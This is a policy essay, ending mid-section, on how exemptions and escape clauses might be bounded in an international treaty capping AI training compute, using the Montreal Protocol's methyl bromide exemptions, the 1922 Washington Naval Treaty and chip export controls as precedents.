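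Governments do seem to use trade exemptions more when they risk less retaliation. Under the old trade regime, users of the main safeguard clause risked retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times. They used the antidumping clause, which carried less risk of retaliation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. When they set up the WTO, they made the main clause easier to use by ruling out legal retaliation for the first three years. Rosendorff and Milner also cite Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which held currencies within agreed bands. It became less tolerant of adjustments, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. WTO judges have overturned many of the measures that countries took under the safeguard clause. A later article, *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, argues that weaker safeguards have made cooperation among the major trading countries harder to sustain.

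Two features of the model limit what it can prove about AI. The first is that it counts gains to governments, which value the political support of firms. An agreement that allows exit at a well-chosen penalty is better for both governments by that measure. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe the same practice less favorably. In their account, leaders set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them give in to an industry when they benefit from doing so, and consumers may be worse off. Under a limit on AI training, everyone whom a dangerous AI model could harm would be in the consumers' position.

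A second objection is that Rosendorff and Milner's model fits trade better than arms control. They note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons have no clause that lets a state step out temporarily. They suggest that interest groups are less organised in arms control and that the military often helps to negotiate the terms, so leaders face fewer surprises. By that reasoning, a limit on AI training belongs with trade, because some of the world's largest companies would lobby against it. But arms treaties may also lack these clauses because a state that spends a permitted year developing a weapon still knows how to build it afterwards.

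### How most agreements leave room

The claim that no agreement is possible without exemptions is too strong for treaties in general. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that only 19% of a random sample of agreements contain escape clauses, while 70% let members withdraw. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* reports that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have end dates. Only 13 of the 234 agreements in the sample have no escape clause, no right of withdrawal and no end date. Governments almost always want some way out, but usually not an escape clause. The 19% figure understates how common exemptions are, however, because it does not count carve-outs and grandfathering.

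An end date can partly replace an exemption. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to support the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. A short agreement with a date for renegotiation satisfied both. Brazil's share of the quota fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement. The United States, which wanted to prop up Latin American economies during the Cold War, would probably not have joined a permanent agreement.

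More generally, Koremenos (2005) found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states use end dates more often when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk. Both conditions would hold for AI. But a short agreement on training has a drawback that the coffee quotas did not. Finke points out that developers who expected it to lapse could use the time until then to prepare for larger efforts afterwards.

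Money is another substitute for exemptions. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017) found in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* that fewer countries join treaties with specific obligations, but that monitoring and enforcement do not keep countries away. Treaties that offer members assistance attract substantially more countries. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is a very specific obligation, so these results suggest that it would deter some states. They also suggest that negotiators could use payments to attract those states while keeping strict inspections.

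### Depth and participation

Downs and colleagues explain why states' high rate of compliance with treaties, which defenders of exemptions sometimes cite, proves little. Governments rarely sign treaties that they expect to break, so they may comply simply because they chose easy ones. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure SALT II was shallow, since it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

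Inspectors could certify perfect compliance with an AI limit that had many exemptions, because the exempt firms would be doing what they had already planned.

Deep agreements are hard to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues imagine two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than 37.19%. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be deep, since developers had already exceeded that limit at least 50 times by mid-2025. The stricter the limit, the more its parties would need strong enforcement, exemptions or both.

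Downs and colleagues suggest that states might sometimes do better with a smaller agreement. If it admits only states that will rarely need to cheat, those states can set and enforce stricter rules. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether governments really have to choose between deep cooperation and a large membership.

There is a theoretical case for starting with a broad agreement. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models members of an agreement who build up a shared good, such as protection from climate change, over time. In the model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones, and a small group of members can grow into a large one. But a little effort from many states adds up in this model because the good accumulates. If catastrophe begins with a single run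 above some size, a broad agreement that permits that run may achieve very little.

### What the chip controls add

The clearest case of an exemption that accompanied cooperation is the bargain with allies over chipmaking tools. American controls on these tools could not work alone, since ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese. Casey notes that by 1969 Congress already required the president to consider whether foreign suppliers sold the same goods before controlling them, and to coordinate with allies if they did. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on advanced tools in 2023, and in December 2024 BIS exempted both countries from its new rule on foreign-made tools.

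The exemption freed Dutch and Japanese firms from American licences but left them under their own governments' controls. This suggests that governments accept a restriction more easily if they administer it themselves. An AI agreement could do the same by letting each state enforce the limit at home with its own inspectors. The case is much weaker evidence that governments need permission to exceed a limit. The exemption's effect is also unclear, because both governments had already imposed controls and Washington could have threatened to apply its own rule to their firms.

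Defenders of exemptions also argue that refusing them helps China. Chinese state media use each refusal to divide the United States from its partners. In a commentary that Lee quotes, *Global Times* complained that Washington was leaving South Korea with "much of the commercial and strategic cost". Firms may also turn to Chinese suppliers such as AMEC, whose etching machines Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly tested for their plants in China.

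These plants mainly use tools from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). American toolmakers have a lot to lose in China. Applied Materials made $8.53 billion of sales there in its 2025 financial year, 30% of its total. Deutsche Bank's forecast implies that four Chinese toolmakers could take almost 40% of the Chinese market in 2026, excluding lithography.

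The tests of Chinese tools, which Samsung denies, are weak evidence that refusing exemptions strengthens Chinese suppliers, because they reportedly began before Washington revoked the companies' open-ended status. Price could also explain the tests, since Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights said Chinese tools were 20 to 30% cheaper than comparable machines from the big foreign suppliers. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that firms look for substitutes when they doubt an exemption will last.

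The argument applies to AI only if someone outside the agreement can supply what its members withhold. Under export controls, China is both the target and the alternative supplier. If the United States and China both signed a treaty, a state refused an exemption would have few places to buy advanced chips. If China stayed out, refusals could send customers to Chinese chipmakers, much as defenders of exemptions fear.

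### A trained model cannot be recalled

An escape clause works when a country can undo what it did while excused. A country that raises a tariff for three years can lower it again. Its trading partners lose some sales, but they can be compensated, and afterwards the agreement is as useful as before.

A trained model is a file of numbers. Whoever holds it can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. When a firm's permission to train expires, the firm must stop training, but it still has the model. The government could order the firm to delete it, but nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

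In the invented example, at a price of 20, each state could count on the other's restraint in four years out of five, which was worth 8 a year. Suppose instead that the first exit gives a state a dangerous model, so that its later restraint is worth nothing to the other. Each state has only about an 11% chance of getting through ten years without a crisis. The other's restraint would be worth an average of about 3.6 a year over that period, while membership would still cost 7.2 a year. Neither state would sign, even though the price of the exit has not changed.

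Defenders of exemptions could answer that inspectors might keep an exempt model at a single supervised site and delete it if it proved dangerous. This would help if the host government did not want to keep the model. But the engineers would remember what they had learned, and deletion would not undo damage already done.

Many exemptions do not have this problem. A data centre that runs existing models under a waiver can stop when the waiver ends. A chip plant allowed to stay open for two more years can then close, and the chips it made will wear out or become obsolete within several years. Escape-clause theory supports exemptions like these, but gives far less support to allowing a training run above the limit. These exemptions would also relieve much of the loss from sunk investment.

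Exemptions can be defended even for training runs, because a state that stays outside the agreement can train without any limit, and nobody can recall its models. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations about every four months without inspections. A member with a waiver for one run of 10²⁶ operations would be much less dangerous. An outsider could also break up the agreement. Finke thinks that if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, the signatories might claim a fundamental change of circumstances, which in some cases lets a state leave a treaty.

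### Would the state stay out?

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a particular state would do if it were refused. Suppose that one exempt run would do 1 unit of expected harm and that the same state outside the agreement would do 10. If the exemption is certain to bring the state in, granting it is better when the chance that the state would otherwise stay out is above 10%. If four other members then demand the same exemption and the harms add up, the exempt runs do 5 units of harm, and that chance has to be above 50%. If the total harm depends only on the largest run, the four extra runs add little, and the threshold stays close to 10%.

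States differ greatly in how likely they are to refuse to sign without an exemption. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, and an agreement would have little point if either stayed out, so each could credibly refuse. A smaller state that hosts foreign data centres is in a weaker position, because it depends on imported chips and Finke expects members to press other states to sign. The states with the strongest claim to need an exemption are therefore the ones whose exemptions could release the most compute from the limits.

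Negotiators cannot learn which governments need an exemption by asking them, because every government has a reason to say that it will not sign without one. Charging for exemptions does not settle the question either, because a government that would have signed anyway might value an exemption enough to bid just as much as one that would have refused.

Negotiators could learn more about why a government wants an exemption by offering it compensation instead. A government worried about stranded data centres should accept a payment that covers its losses, unless it doubts the money would keep coming. If it turns down full and reliable compensation and still insists on the training run, it probably wants the model. It may well stay out of the agreement if it is refused an exemption, but it is also the government that the other parties have most reason to fear exempting.

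## How the ozone and naval treaties limited their exemptions

COCOM's exceptions grew in value, but two other agreements kept their exemptions within limits. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, let farmers in rich countries keep using a banned pesticide, methyl bromide, if their governments justified the amount every year. That exemption fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2026. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan kept a battleship that the first proposal would have scrapped, and its two main rivals got ships in return.

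### The test for a critical use

Growers inject methyl bromide, a gas, into the soil before planting to kill weeds, fungi and other pests. It is highly toxic to people and destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, and developing countries by 2015.

Some growers had no replacement by then, so the parties allowed exemptions for "critical" uses and wrote a test for them. *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), reproduces the test. A government may call a use critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Users must also keep emissions as low as they feasibly can, and nobody may produce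 new methyl bromide while existing stocks would be enough.

Rich countries must also show that they have research programmes to develop substitutes, so a government that holds an exemption has to work towards ending it. The Huawei licence and the suspension of the affiliates rule had no written test for renewal.

### The yearly round

In the United States, growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the government reviewed the applications and asked the parties to approve a total, and EPA then issued a rule that let companies produce that amount. A round took up to three years, and growers who wanted the gas for 2015 had to apply by August 2012.

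A committee of experts reviews each government's request before the parties decide. In 2024 it had 18 members from 15 countries, none from Canada, the only country that applied that year. The committee checks requests against standard doses. Suppose a strawberry nursery wants to treat ten hectares with a common mixture that is two-thirds methyl bromide, at 400 kilograms per hectare. It would need about 2.7 tonnes of methyl bromide. The committee's standard for certified nursery plants is 20 grams per square metre, or 200 kilograms per hectare, so it would recommend two tonnes unless local rules required a higher dose.

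The committee can also reply that it cannot assess a request until the government sends more information. When a government asks for a renewal, the committee starts from the last approved amount. The parties have told governments to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances.

### Tonnage from 2005 to 2025

The table gives tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses. From 2015 the totals include developing countries.

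| Year | Requested by all countries | Approved for all countries | Requested by the US | Approved for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 7,418 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,958 | 4,262 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,388 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 692 | 562 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 377 | 377 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 147 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
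| 2021 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

In 2005, the first year of the ban on methyl bromide, the United States asked for larger exemptions than all the other applicants together, and the parties approved an amount equal to 37% of its baseline. The European Union received 4,393 tonnes that year. Under the same test for exemptions, the European Union needed none by 2009, but the United States did not reach that point until 2017.

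The decline came mainly from governments asking for less. Their requests fell by 84% between 2005 and 2011, while the parties approved 14 to 22% less than requested in every row before 2025. Requests fell as growers found substitutes, and governments knew that the committee would compare each request with the last approval.

The figures overstate how quickly growers gave up the gas, because some had stocks from before the ban. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 in 2005. TEAP therefore warns that falling exemptions are not direct evidence that growers had adopted alternatives. It also suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks remain in developing countries.

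The last exemption went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, and the parties renewed it every year for two decades. The nursery's methyl bromide allowance rose from 6.8 tonnes in 2005 to 8.0 in 2007, then fell and stayed at 5.3 from 2011 to 2020. The provincial government had banned the main chemical substitutes because islanders drink the groundwater. It kept the ban, so the nursery still needed the exemption, although groundwater tests since 2015 had detected neither methyl bromide nor chloropicrin, one of the substitutes. The nursery eventually switched to growing plants indoors without soil.

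*Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol approved 2.85 tonnes for 2025, enough for about 14 hectares, and noted Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026. No country applied in 2026, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026).

This record supports the premise that governments renew exemptions, but gives little support to the premise that they widen them. Governments renewed Canada's exemption twenty times, but the total for all countries rose only twice, in 2015, when developing countries became subject to the ban, and in 2023, when South Africa requested an exemption again after a year without a request.

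Funding helped keep the later exemptions small. By their 2015 deadline, developing countries had replaced 91.5% of controlled uses, largely through projects that the treaty's Multilateral Fund and donor governments paid for. Only four developing countries received critical-use exemptions.

### The same gas without a cap

The parties exempted a second group of uses from the ban without any limit on tonnage. These are quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, in which exporters and port authorities fumigate logs, fruit and grain with methyl bromide to stop pests from crossing borders. Nobody has to apply for permission under the treaty, and governments only report how much they use.

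Companies produced 8,935 tonnes of methyl bromide for these purposes in 2024, more than half of what critical users were entitled to in 2005. Reported consumption was about 8,000 tonnes, roughly 2,800 times Canada's final allowance. Trends differ by country. India's consumption rose by 10% over three years to 1,706 tonnes, while American consumption stayed around 1,600. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 in 2022, but used 26 in 2024. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere had been falling for years, but has fallen little, if at all, since 2019. TEAP expects no further decline unless countries reduce the 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes that escape each year from quarantine treatments or unknown sources.

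Uses also shift from a capped exemption to an uncapped one. The United States is the only country that counts soil fumigation in plant nurseries as a quarantine treatment. TEAP reported that American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes for this in 2009, a third of the country's critical-use exemption that year. The Canadian nursery had to justify 7.5 tonnes for the same season under the stricter procedure.

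Methyl bromide had two kinds of exemption, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. The exemption with a test and a yearly decision shrank to nothing, while the quarantine exemption did not. But some of that gap would probably have appeared under identical rules. A strawberry grower can change methods alone, whereas an exporter needs the importing country to accept the new treatment. India, for example, requires methyl bromide on logs from Uruguay. Quarantine treatments also have to kill almost every insect, and demand for them can grow with trade.

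These differences explain less about pre-shipment treatments, for which TEAP considers several alternatives at least as effective as methyl bromide. New Zealand's experience also suggests that users could have moved faster. The country tightened its limit on methyl bromide in the air from 5 parts per million to 1, and the cost of using the gas doubled as companies installed equipment to recapture it. Exporters turned to fumigating with phosphine and stripping the bark from logs. However, part of the reduction in methyl bromide use came from moving fumigation to India, where workers now treat the logs on arrival.

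Undeclared use may be as large a problem as the exemption. TEAP cites research that estimated unexplained emissions in China at 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, which is comparable to the world's quarantine consumption. Nobody has identified the source, so this is not proof of cheating.

### Japan's demand for the *Mutsu*

The Washington treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers scrap the ships they were building and start no new ones for ten years. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to keep their fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. Each could keep one recently completed ship. Japan had chosen the *Nagato*, so it would have to scrap the *Nagato*'s nearly finished sister ship, the *Mutsu*.

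Japan refused, and the talks stalled on 30 November. Hughes, Arthur Balfour of Britain and Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, discussed the dispute privately from 12 to 14 December. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Hughes said that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would "have to build". The negotiators cared about ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, which took account of its lessons. With the *Mutsu*, Japan would have two such ships and the United States one. Britain had only the *Hood*, which its designers had altered after the battle.

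The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives the terms of the exchange.

| Country | Newest ship in the first proposal | Ships added | Older ships given up in return | Final tonnage of capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Nagato* | *Mutsu* | Older tonnage | 301,320 |
| United States | *Maryland* | *Colorado*, *West Virginia* | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* | 525,850 |
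| Britain | *Hood* | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* | 558,950 |

Balfour wanted two larger ships of a design Britain had already ordered, but Hughes held him to 35,000 tons. In May 1922 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain had to start its two ships that financial year or could reconsider them the next. According to Hansard (1922), Austen Chamberlain replied that Britain had accepted the first proposal only on condition that the other powers did so without reservation, and that it had "no alternative" once the Americans insisted on completing their two ships.

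One exemption thus led to five extra ships, much as critics of exemptions would predict. The demands stopped there because the treaty listed by name every existing ship that a country could keep, and no country could apply for another later. Countries could keep requesting exemptions under a clause that lets an official approve further cases.

The sources disagree about whether Japan would have rejected the treaty without the *Mutsu*. Navy General Board calls the ship a non-negotiable demand. A press cable of December 1921 in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, reported that Japan had accepted the ratio unconditionally but made an "earnest plea" for the ship because of public feeling at home. National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Kato thought Japan would benefit from a treaty that shrank the American fleet. Hughes may have let Japan keep a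 ship it would have given up, but he had no safe way to find out.

### Relief for the owner and compensation for the rivals

Permission to keep the *Mutsu* kept Japan from losing the money it had spent on the ship, but it disadvantaged the United States and Britain, which had agreed to scrap ships in the belief that Japan would scrap its own. The four other ships compensated them for that loss. A treaty can also grant a waiver without compensating the other parties, which helps the owner but leaves its rivals worse off.

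Hughes was restoring the balance in modern ships, of which the United States ended up with three, Japan with two, and Britain with two besides the *Hood*. Total tonnage would not have shown that Japan's rivals had lost anything. Even with the *Mutsu*, Japan had about 60% of the tonnage that the treaty first allotted to the United States, almost exactly the agreed ratio, and 57% after the two American additions.

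The American compensation also kept the United States from wasting money it had already spent. The *Colorado* and *West Virginia* were more than 90% complete, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog. Hughes had first chosen their sister ship, the *Washington*, but switched to the *West Virginia* because he wanted to finish the ship on which the country had spent the most. The US Navy sank the *Washington* as a target in 1924. Britain had no ships near completion, so it received only the right to build new ones.

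Compensation in kind suits a treaty whose members mainly want to keep a balance and save money. Because the United States and Britain scrapped six older ships, their combined tonnage rose by only 3,700 tons. Under a limit on AI training, the equivalent would be to allow China a large training run because an American firm had been allowed one. This would restore the balance between the two governments but add to the training that both had agreed to prevent. Payments to the owner, like those that helped developing countries replace methyl bromide, would ease the loss without adding any training.

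### Carriers from unfinished hulls

The treaty let countries convert some other half-built ships into aircraft carriers. It limited each carrier to 27,000 tons, but Article IX let each country build two of up to 33,000 tons and use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

These conversions counted against each country's total allowance for carriers. Two ships of 33,000 tons would take up about half of the 135,000 tons allowed to the United States or Britain and 81% of Japan's 81,000. France and Italy, with 60,000 each, could not build two at full size. A navy that used the exemption gave up carriers it could have built later, so the clause let countries make use of money already spent without raising their total allowances.

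The *Lexington* and her sister each displaced about 36,000 tons, 3,000 over the limit. The United States justified the excess with another clause, which let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. This was a generous reading, because the clause was about reconstructing ships that a country already had.

### Which of these conditions AI training has

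The naval treaty had no outside reviewers, and its members relied on ships being large, slow to build and easy to count. Each government had to tell the others when it laid a replacement ship's keel and how big the ship would be. Governments had to remove the guns and other essential equipment from a condemned ship within six months and finish scrapping it within eighteen. The treaty and its limits on capital ships expired at the end of 1936 because Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave, not because of exemptions.

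AI training most resembles the warships limited by the naval treaty in that it can be measured. Researchers have already traced most frontier chips to an owner, and a monitored data centre can record the operations it performs. But a count of operations does not capture the quality of the algorithms and data, much as a count of tons did not capture the difference between the *Mutsu* and an older battleship.

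Cheaper substitutes did much to reduce exemptions for methyl bromide, but substitutes would help less with AI. A grower who switches to indoor plants no longer needs the exemption and no longer releases the gas. A data centre owner has a similar substitute if it can earn enough by running existing models. A developer that wants a more capable model can substitute better algorithms and better data for computing power, and Finke expects these to keep AI advancing under a fixed limit. They would reduce the demand for exemptions but still lead to the same dangerous models.

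No outside body reviews large training runs today, although the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create one. The methyl bromide committee had the fairly narrow task of judging whether a given substitute would control the pests in a given crop at a bearable cost, and it could consult field trials. Reviewers of a training run would have to judge whether a model that does not yet exist will be safe. Finke notes that governments might disagree with an expert council about the overall risk and see its power as a limit on their sovereignty, so he also considers giving it more specific questions. The ozone treaty avoided the sovereignty problem by leaving the final decision to the parties.

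AI training also has no yearly public record. TEAP published every country's requests and approvals by crop, while the US government keeps its chip licences confidential and developers guard the details of their training runs. Publicity seems to have mattered mainly when countries also had to request their exemptions, because governments report their quarantine tonnage every year without having to request it, and it remains large.

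The ozone parties could spend two decades reducing the exemption to zero because ozone damage builds up with each tonne emitted, but a single training run in the first year could defeat a limit on AI.

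## Clauses that could bound exemptions in an agreement on AI training

The clauses of an agreement on AI training would have to prevent a dangerous run from the first day, rather than let exemptions shrink over decades. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations and otherwise follows the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A firm from country A owns a data centre in country C with 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. When the limit takes effect, the firm asks for a five-year exemption, and C threatens to leave the agreement unless the firm gets one.

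Without conditions, the site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in five years, enough for a single run 1,600 times the limit. If C left on the draft treaty's terms, it would lose the site and its supply of new chips, but it could ignore those terms and let the firm train. The draft treaty's notice period is a year. Finke recommends four months, based on how fast companies can build data centres, but the shorter period would leave other members less time to respond.

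The wording in the table is invented for this scenario, though several of the ideas have precedents in treaties on chemicals and trade.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Running only | An exemption may let a site run approved models that predate the agreement. No exemption may permit a training run above the limit. |
| Equal monitoring | Inspectors have the same powers at exempt sites as at all others. |
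| No expansion | An exempt site may not hold more computing speed or memory than on the day the agreement took effect. |
| Falling cap | All exempt sites together may hold 150,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 30,000 fewer each year after that. |
| Lapse | An exemption ends after one year unless the deciding body renews it. Each renewal requires stronger evidence. |
| Outside decision | The host state and the owner's home state do not vote. The deciding body publishes its reasons. |
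| Compensation | The parties may refuse an exemption and instead pay for the owner's losses or buy the site. |
| Offsetting | While an exemption lasts, other parties may withhold benefits of equal value from the host state. |

### Running existing models but never training

The draft treaty already lets owners run existing models under supervision, so the firm would need an exemption for this only in special cases. It might need one at the start, when owners must power off their chips wherever inspectors cannot yet verify their use. An exemption that covered running models but not training them would let the site keep serving customers until inspectors could verify its chip use. The firm would keep much of its income but would not get its five years of training.

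The line between running a model and training one is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it based on the results, so most of the chips only run the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a campaign of about four weeks on roughly 10,500 Nvidia chips, in which 3.9 to 5.4 chips ran the model for every chip that trained it. At those ratios, the site in C could generate attempts for 18,500 to 25,600 training chips elsewhere without training anything itself.

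Negotiators could close this gap by counting the operations that generate the attempts as part of the training run. The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether these operations count. Inspectors would also have to check where the site sends its output. Slow network cables would probably not help, because written attempts need far less bandwidth than the updates that chips exchange during training.

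An existing model could also do research that the agreement forbids, such as designing better training algorithms. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used a capable model this way, which they could do only on chips they monitor. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so they would need to monitor almost every cluster to be confident. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a serious problem. Developers have released much more capable models since, so the later an agreement starts, the more capable the models that an exemption for "existing" models would cover. A list of approved models would be safer than a cut-off date.

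### The same inspections as everyone else

A ban on exempt training works only as well as inspectors can detect training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The site in C would have about 780 pods, which could serve customers but would exchange data too slowly for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables with cameras and visits, without reading the firm's code.

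Limits this strict might allow only text models, because models that handle images or video need more bandwidth. The firm would therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for faster cables. Inspectors could look for training in the chips' power use, but a government could disguise the training by accepting a slower run, perhaps by 20%. A more robust method is to record the power pattern of an approved task while an inspector reads its code, and then watch for departures from that pattern.

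C could also try to weaken the inspections by moving some military work into the building and asking for the lighter inspection that the draft treaty allows at sensitive sites. The agreement could prevent this by allowing a site to have an exemption or lighter inspection, but not both.

Some host states have security reasons to spread out their chips. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is replacing a single ten-square-mile AI campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Dispersal protects chips from attack but gives inspectors more places to visit. The draft treaty forbids members to spread chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible. Scher and colleagues favour concentration partly because other members could then disable the chips more easily if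 a state broke the agreement. Concentrated chips are also easier for an enemy to destroy, so a government in the Emirates' position would have reason to resist this rule even if it did not intend to cheat.

### Maintenance without expansion

Samsung, SK Hynix and the US government could disagree about whether a plant was expanding because they had not settled on a unit of capacity. For data centres, the draft treaty already provides most of what a no-expansion clause needs. Members must register the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of their chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. The firm in C could therefore install new chips only after inspectors had certified the destruction of old ones with the same total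 capacity.

Limiting the number of chips would not be enough, because the firm could replace each H100 with a much faster processor. A limit on H100-equivalents would account for speed but not memory, which also affects what a site can do. The draft treaty therefore limits both, and lets a cluster go unmonitored only if it has at most 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At the same ratio, the site's ceiling would be 100,000 H100-equivalents and 8 million gigabytes.

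Exemptions for chip plants are harder to bound. A register of machines would have settled the argument over the empty building at SK Hynix's Dalian plant, since every machine added there would have raised the count. But it would not show whether a replacement machine was also an upgrade, so the clause would also need to limit the plant's output, in both wafers and bits.

### A falling cap on all exemptions

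A cap on the total keeps officials who judge each request separately from making a series of reasonable decisions that together exempt far too much. The cap of 150,000 H100-equivalents in the table is about 1% of the roughly 15 million that customers had received by late 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The cap is a fixed number because a percentage would let exemptions grow with the world's supply of chips.

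The site in C would take up two thirds of the cap in the first year. By the third year the cap would be 90,000, too low for the site even if nobody else had an exemption, so the firm could not get five years at full size. Other applicants would also have a reason to oppose its request, much as rival firms did when importers asked the US Congress for tariff relief.

The obvious way to get around a cap on exemptions is to create a category it does not cover, such as quarantine treatments with methyl bromide. The cap would therefore have to cover every kind of exemption, including the draft treaty's carve-outs for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

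Even a complete cap limits the wrong quantity if the danger comes from one large run. In the fifth year the cap would still allow 30,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four days. The cap works well only alongside a ban on exempt training.

### Lapse by default and the investor's horizon

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, gives countries exemptions that expire after five years unless the parties extend them. Only South Korea has used the extension procedure, according to the convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. Once no country is registered for a type of exemption, no country may register for it again, according to the convention's *Expiration and Withdrawal*. The Minamata Convention on mercury has a similar five-year limit, and its parties may extend an exemption for up to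 five more years on request.

Under these rules, a country that wants more time must act to get it. The single use of the Stockholm procedure is encouraging, but the availability of substitutes for the chemicals may have contributed as much as the rule did.

An AI agreement could make each renewal of an exemption harder to get than the last. For the first renewal, a firm might have to show that its exemption was no larger than necessary. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* applies this test to temporary trade barriers. For the second, an independent auditor might have to confirm that the firm had carried out a plan to manage without the exemption. For the third, every party to the agreement might have to approve.

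The firm's best response would be to keep spending on the site so that each refusal would cost it more. The deciding body could counter this by ignoring any money the firm spent after it first got the exemption. A firm could also apply just before the deadline and argue that there is no time to decide. The Minamata parties adopted a timetable for extension requests in November 2025.

A yearly renewal deadline conflicts with the way investors finance data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A lender that cannot count on the next renewal will want to recover its money sooner, which similarly makes each year of operation more expensive.

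This conflict is milder for equipment the firm has already bought, because the firm will run it as long as the income exceeds the running costs. For replacement chips, a non-renewable five-year term might be better than yearly renewals. Lenders could plan around the end date, and the permitted capacity could still fall each year. The parties would give up their yearly review, which is reasonable if the firm may only run existing models but would be reckless if it may also train new ones. Yearly review would not make training safe either, because the firm would already have a new model by the first renewal.

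### A decision without the applicant's state

Neither A nor C would vote on the firm's request. This rule would work badly in the draft treaty's council, which initially has only two members. If A were the United States, China alone would decide whether an American firm could keep its site running. The council would need more members or would have to delegate such decisions to a panel from states with little at stake. The United States and China might accept a panel that only gave advice, as the methyl bromide committee did.

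Abstaining on their own firms' requests would not stop Washington and Beijing from trading approvals, because each could still vote for the other's firms. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make such trades easier to spot, especially if similar requests got different answers. The Stockholm Convention's register lists each country that holds an exemption and when the exemption expires, according to the convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*.

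Firms would object that publishing the reasons for an exemption could reveal their customers or designs. The panel could withhold those details but publish the size of the site, its permitted uses and when permission ends. Publication alone would not keep the number of exemptions down. The US programme of exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs published the requests it received and still approved most of them.

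### Paying the owner instead

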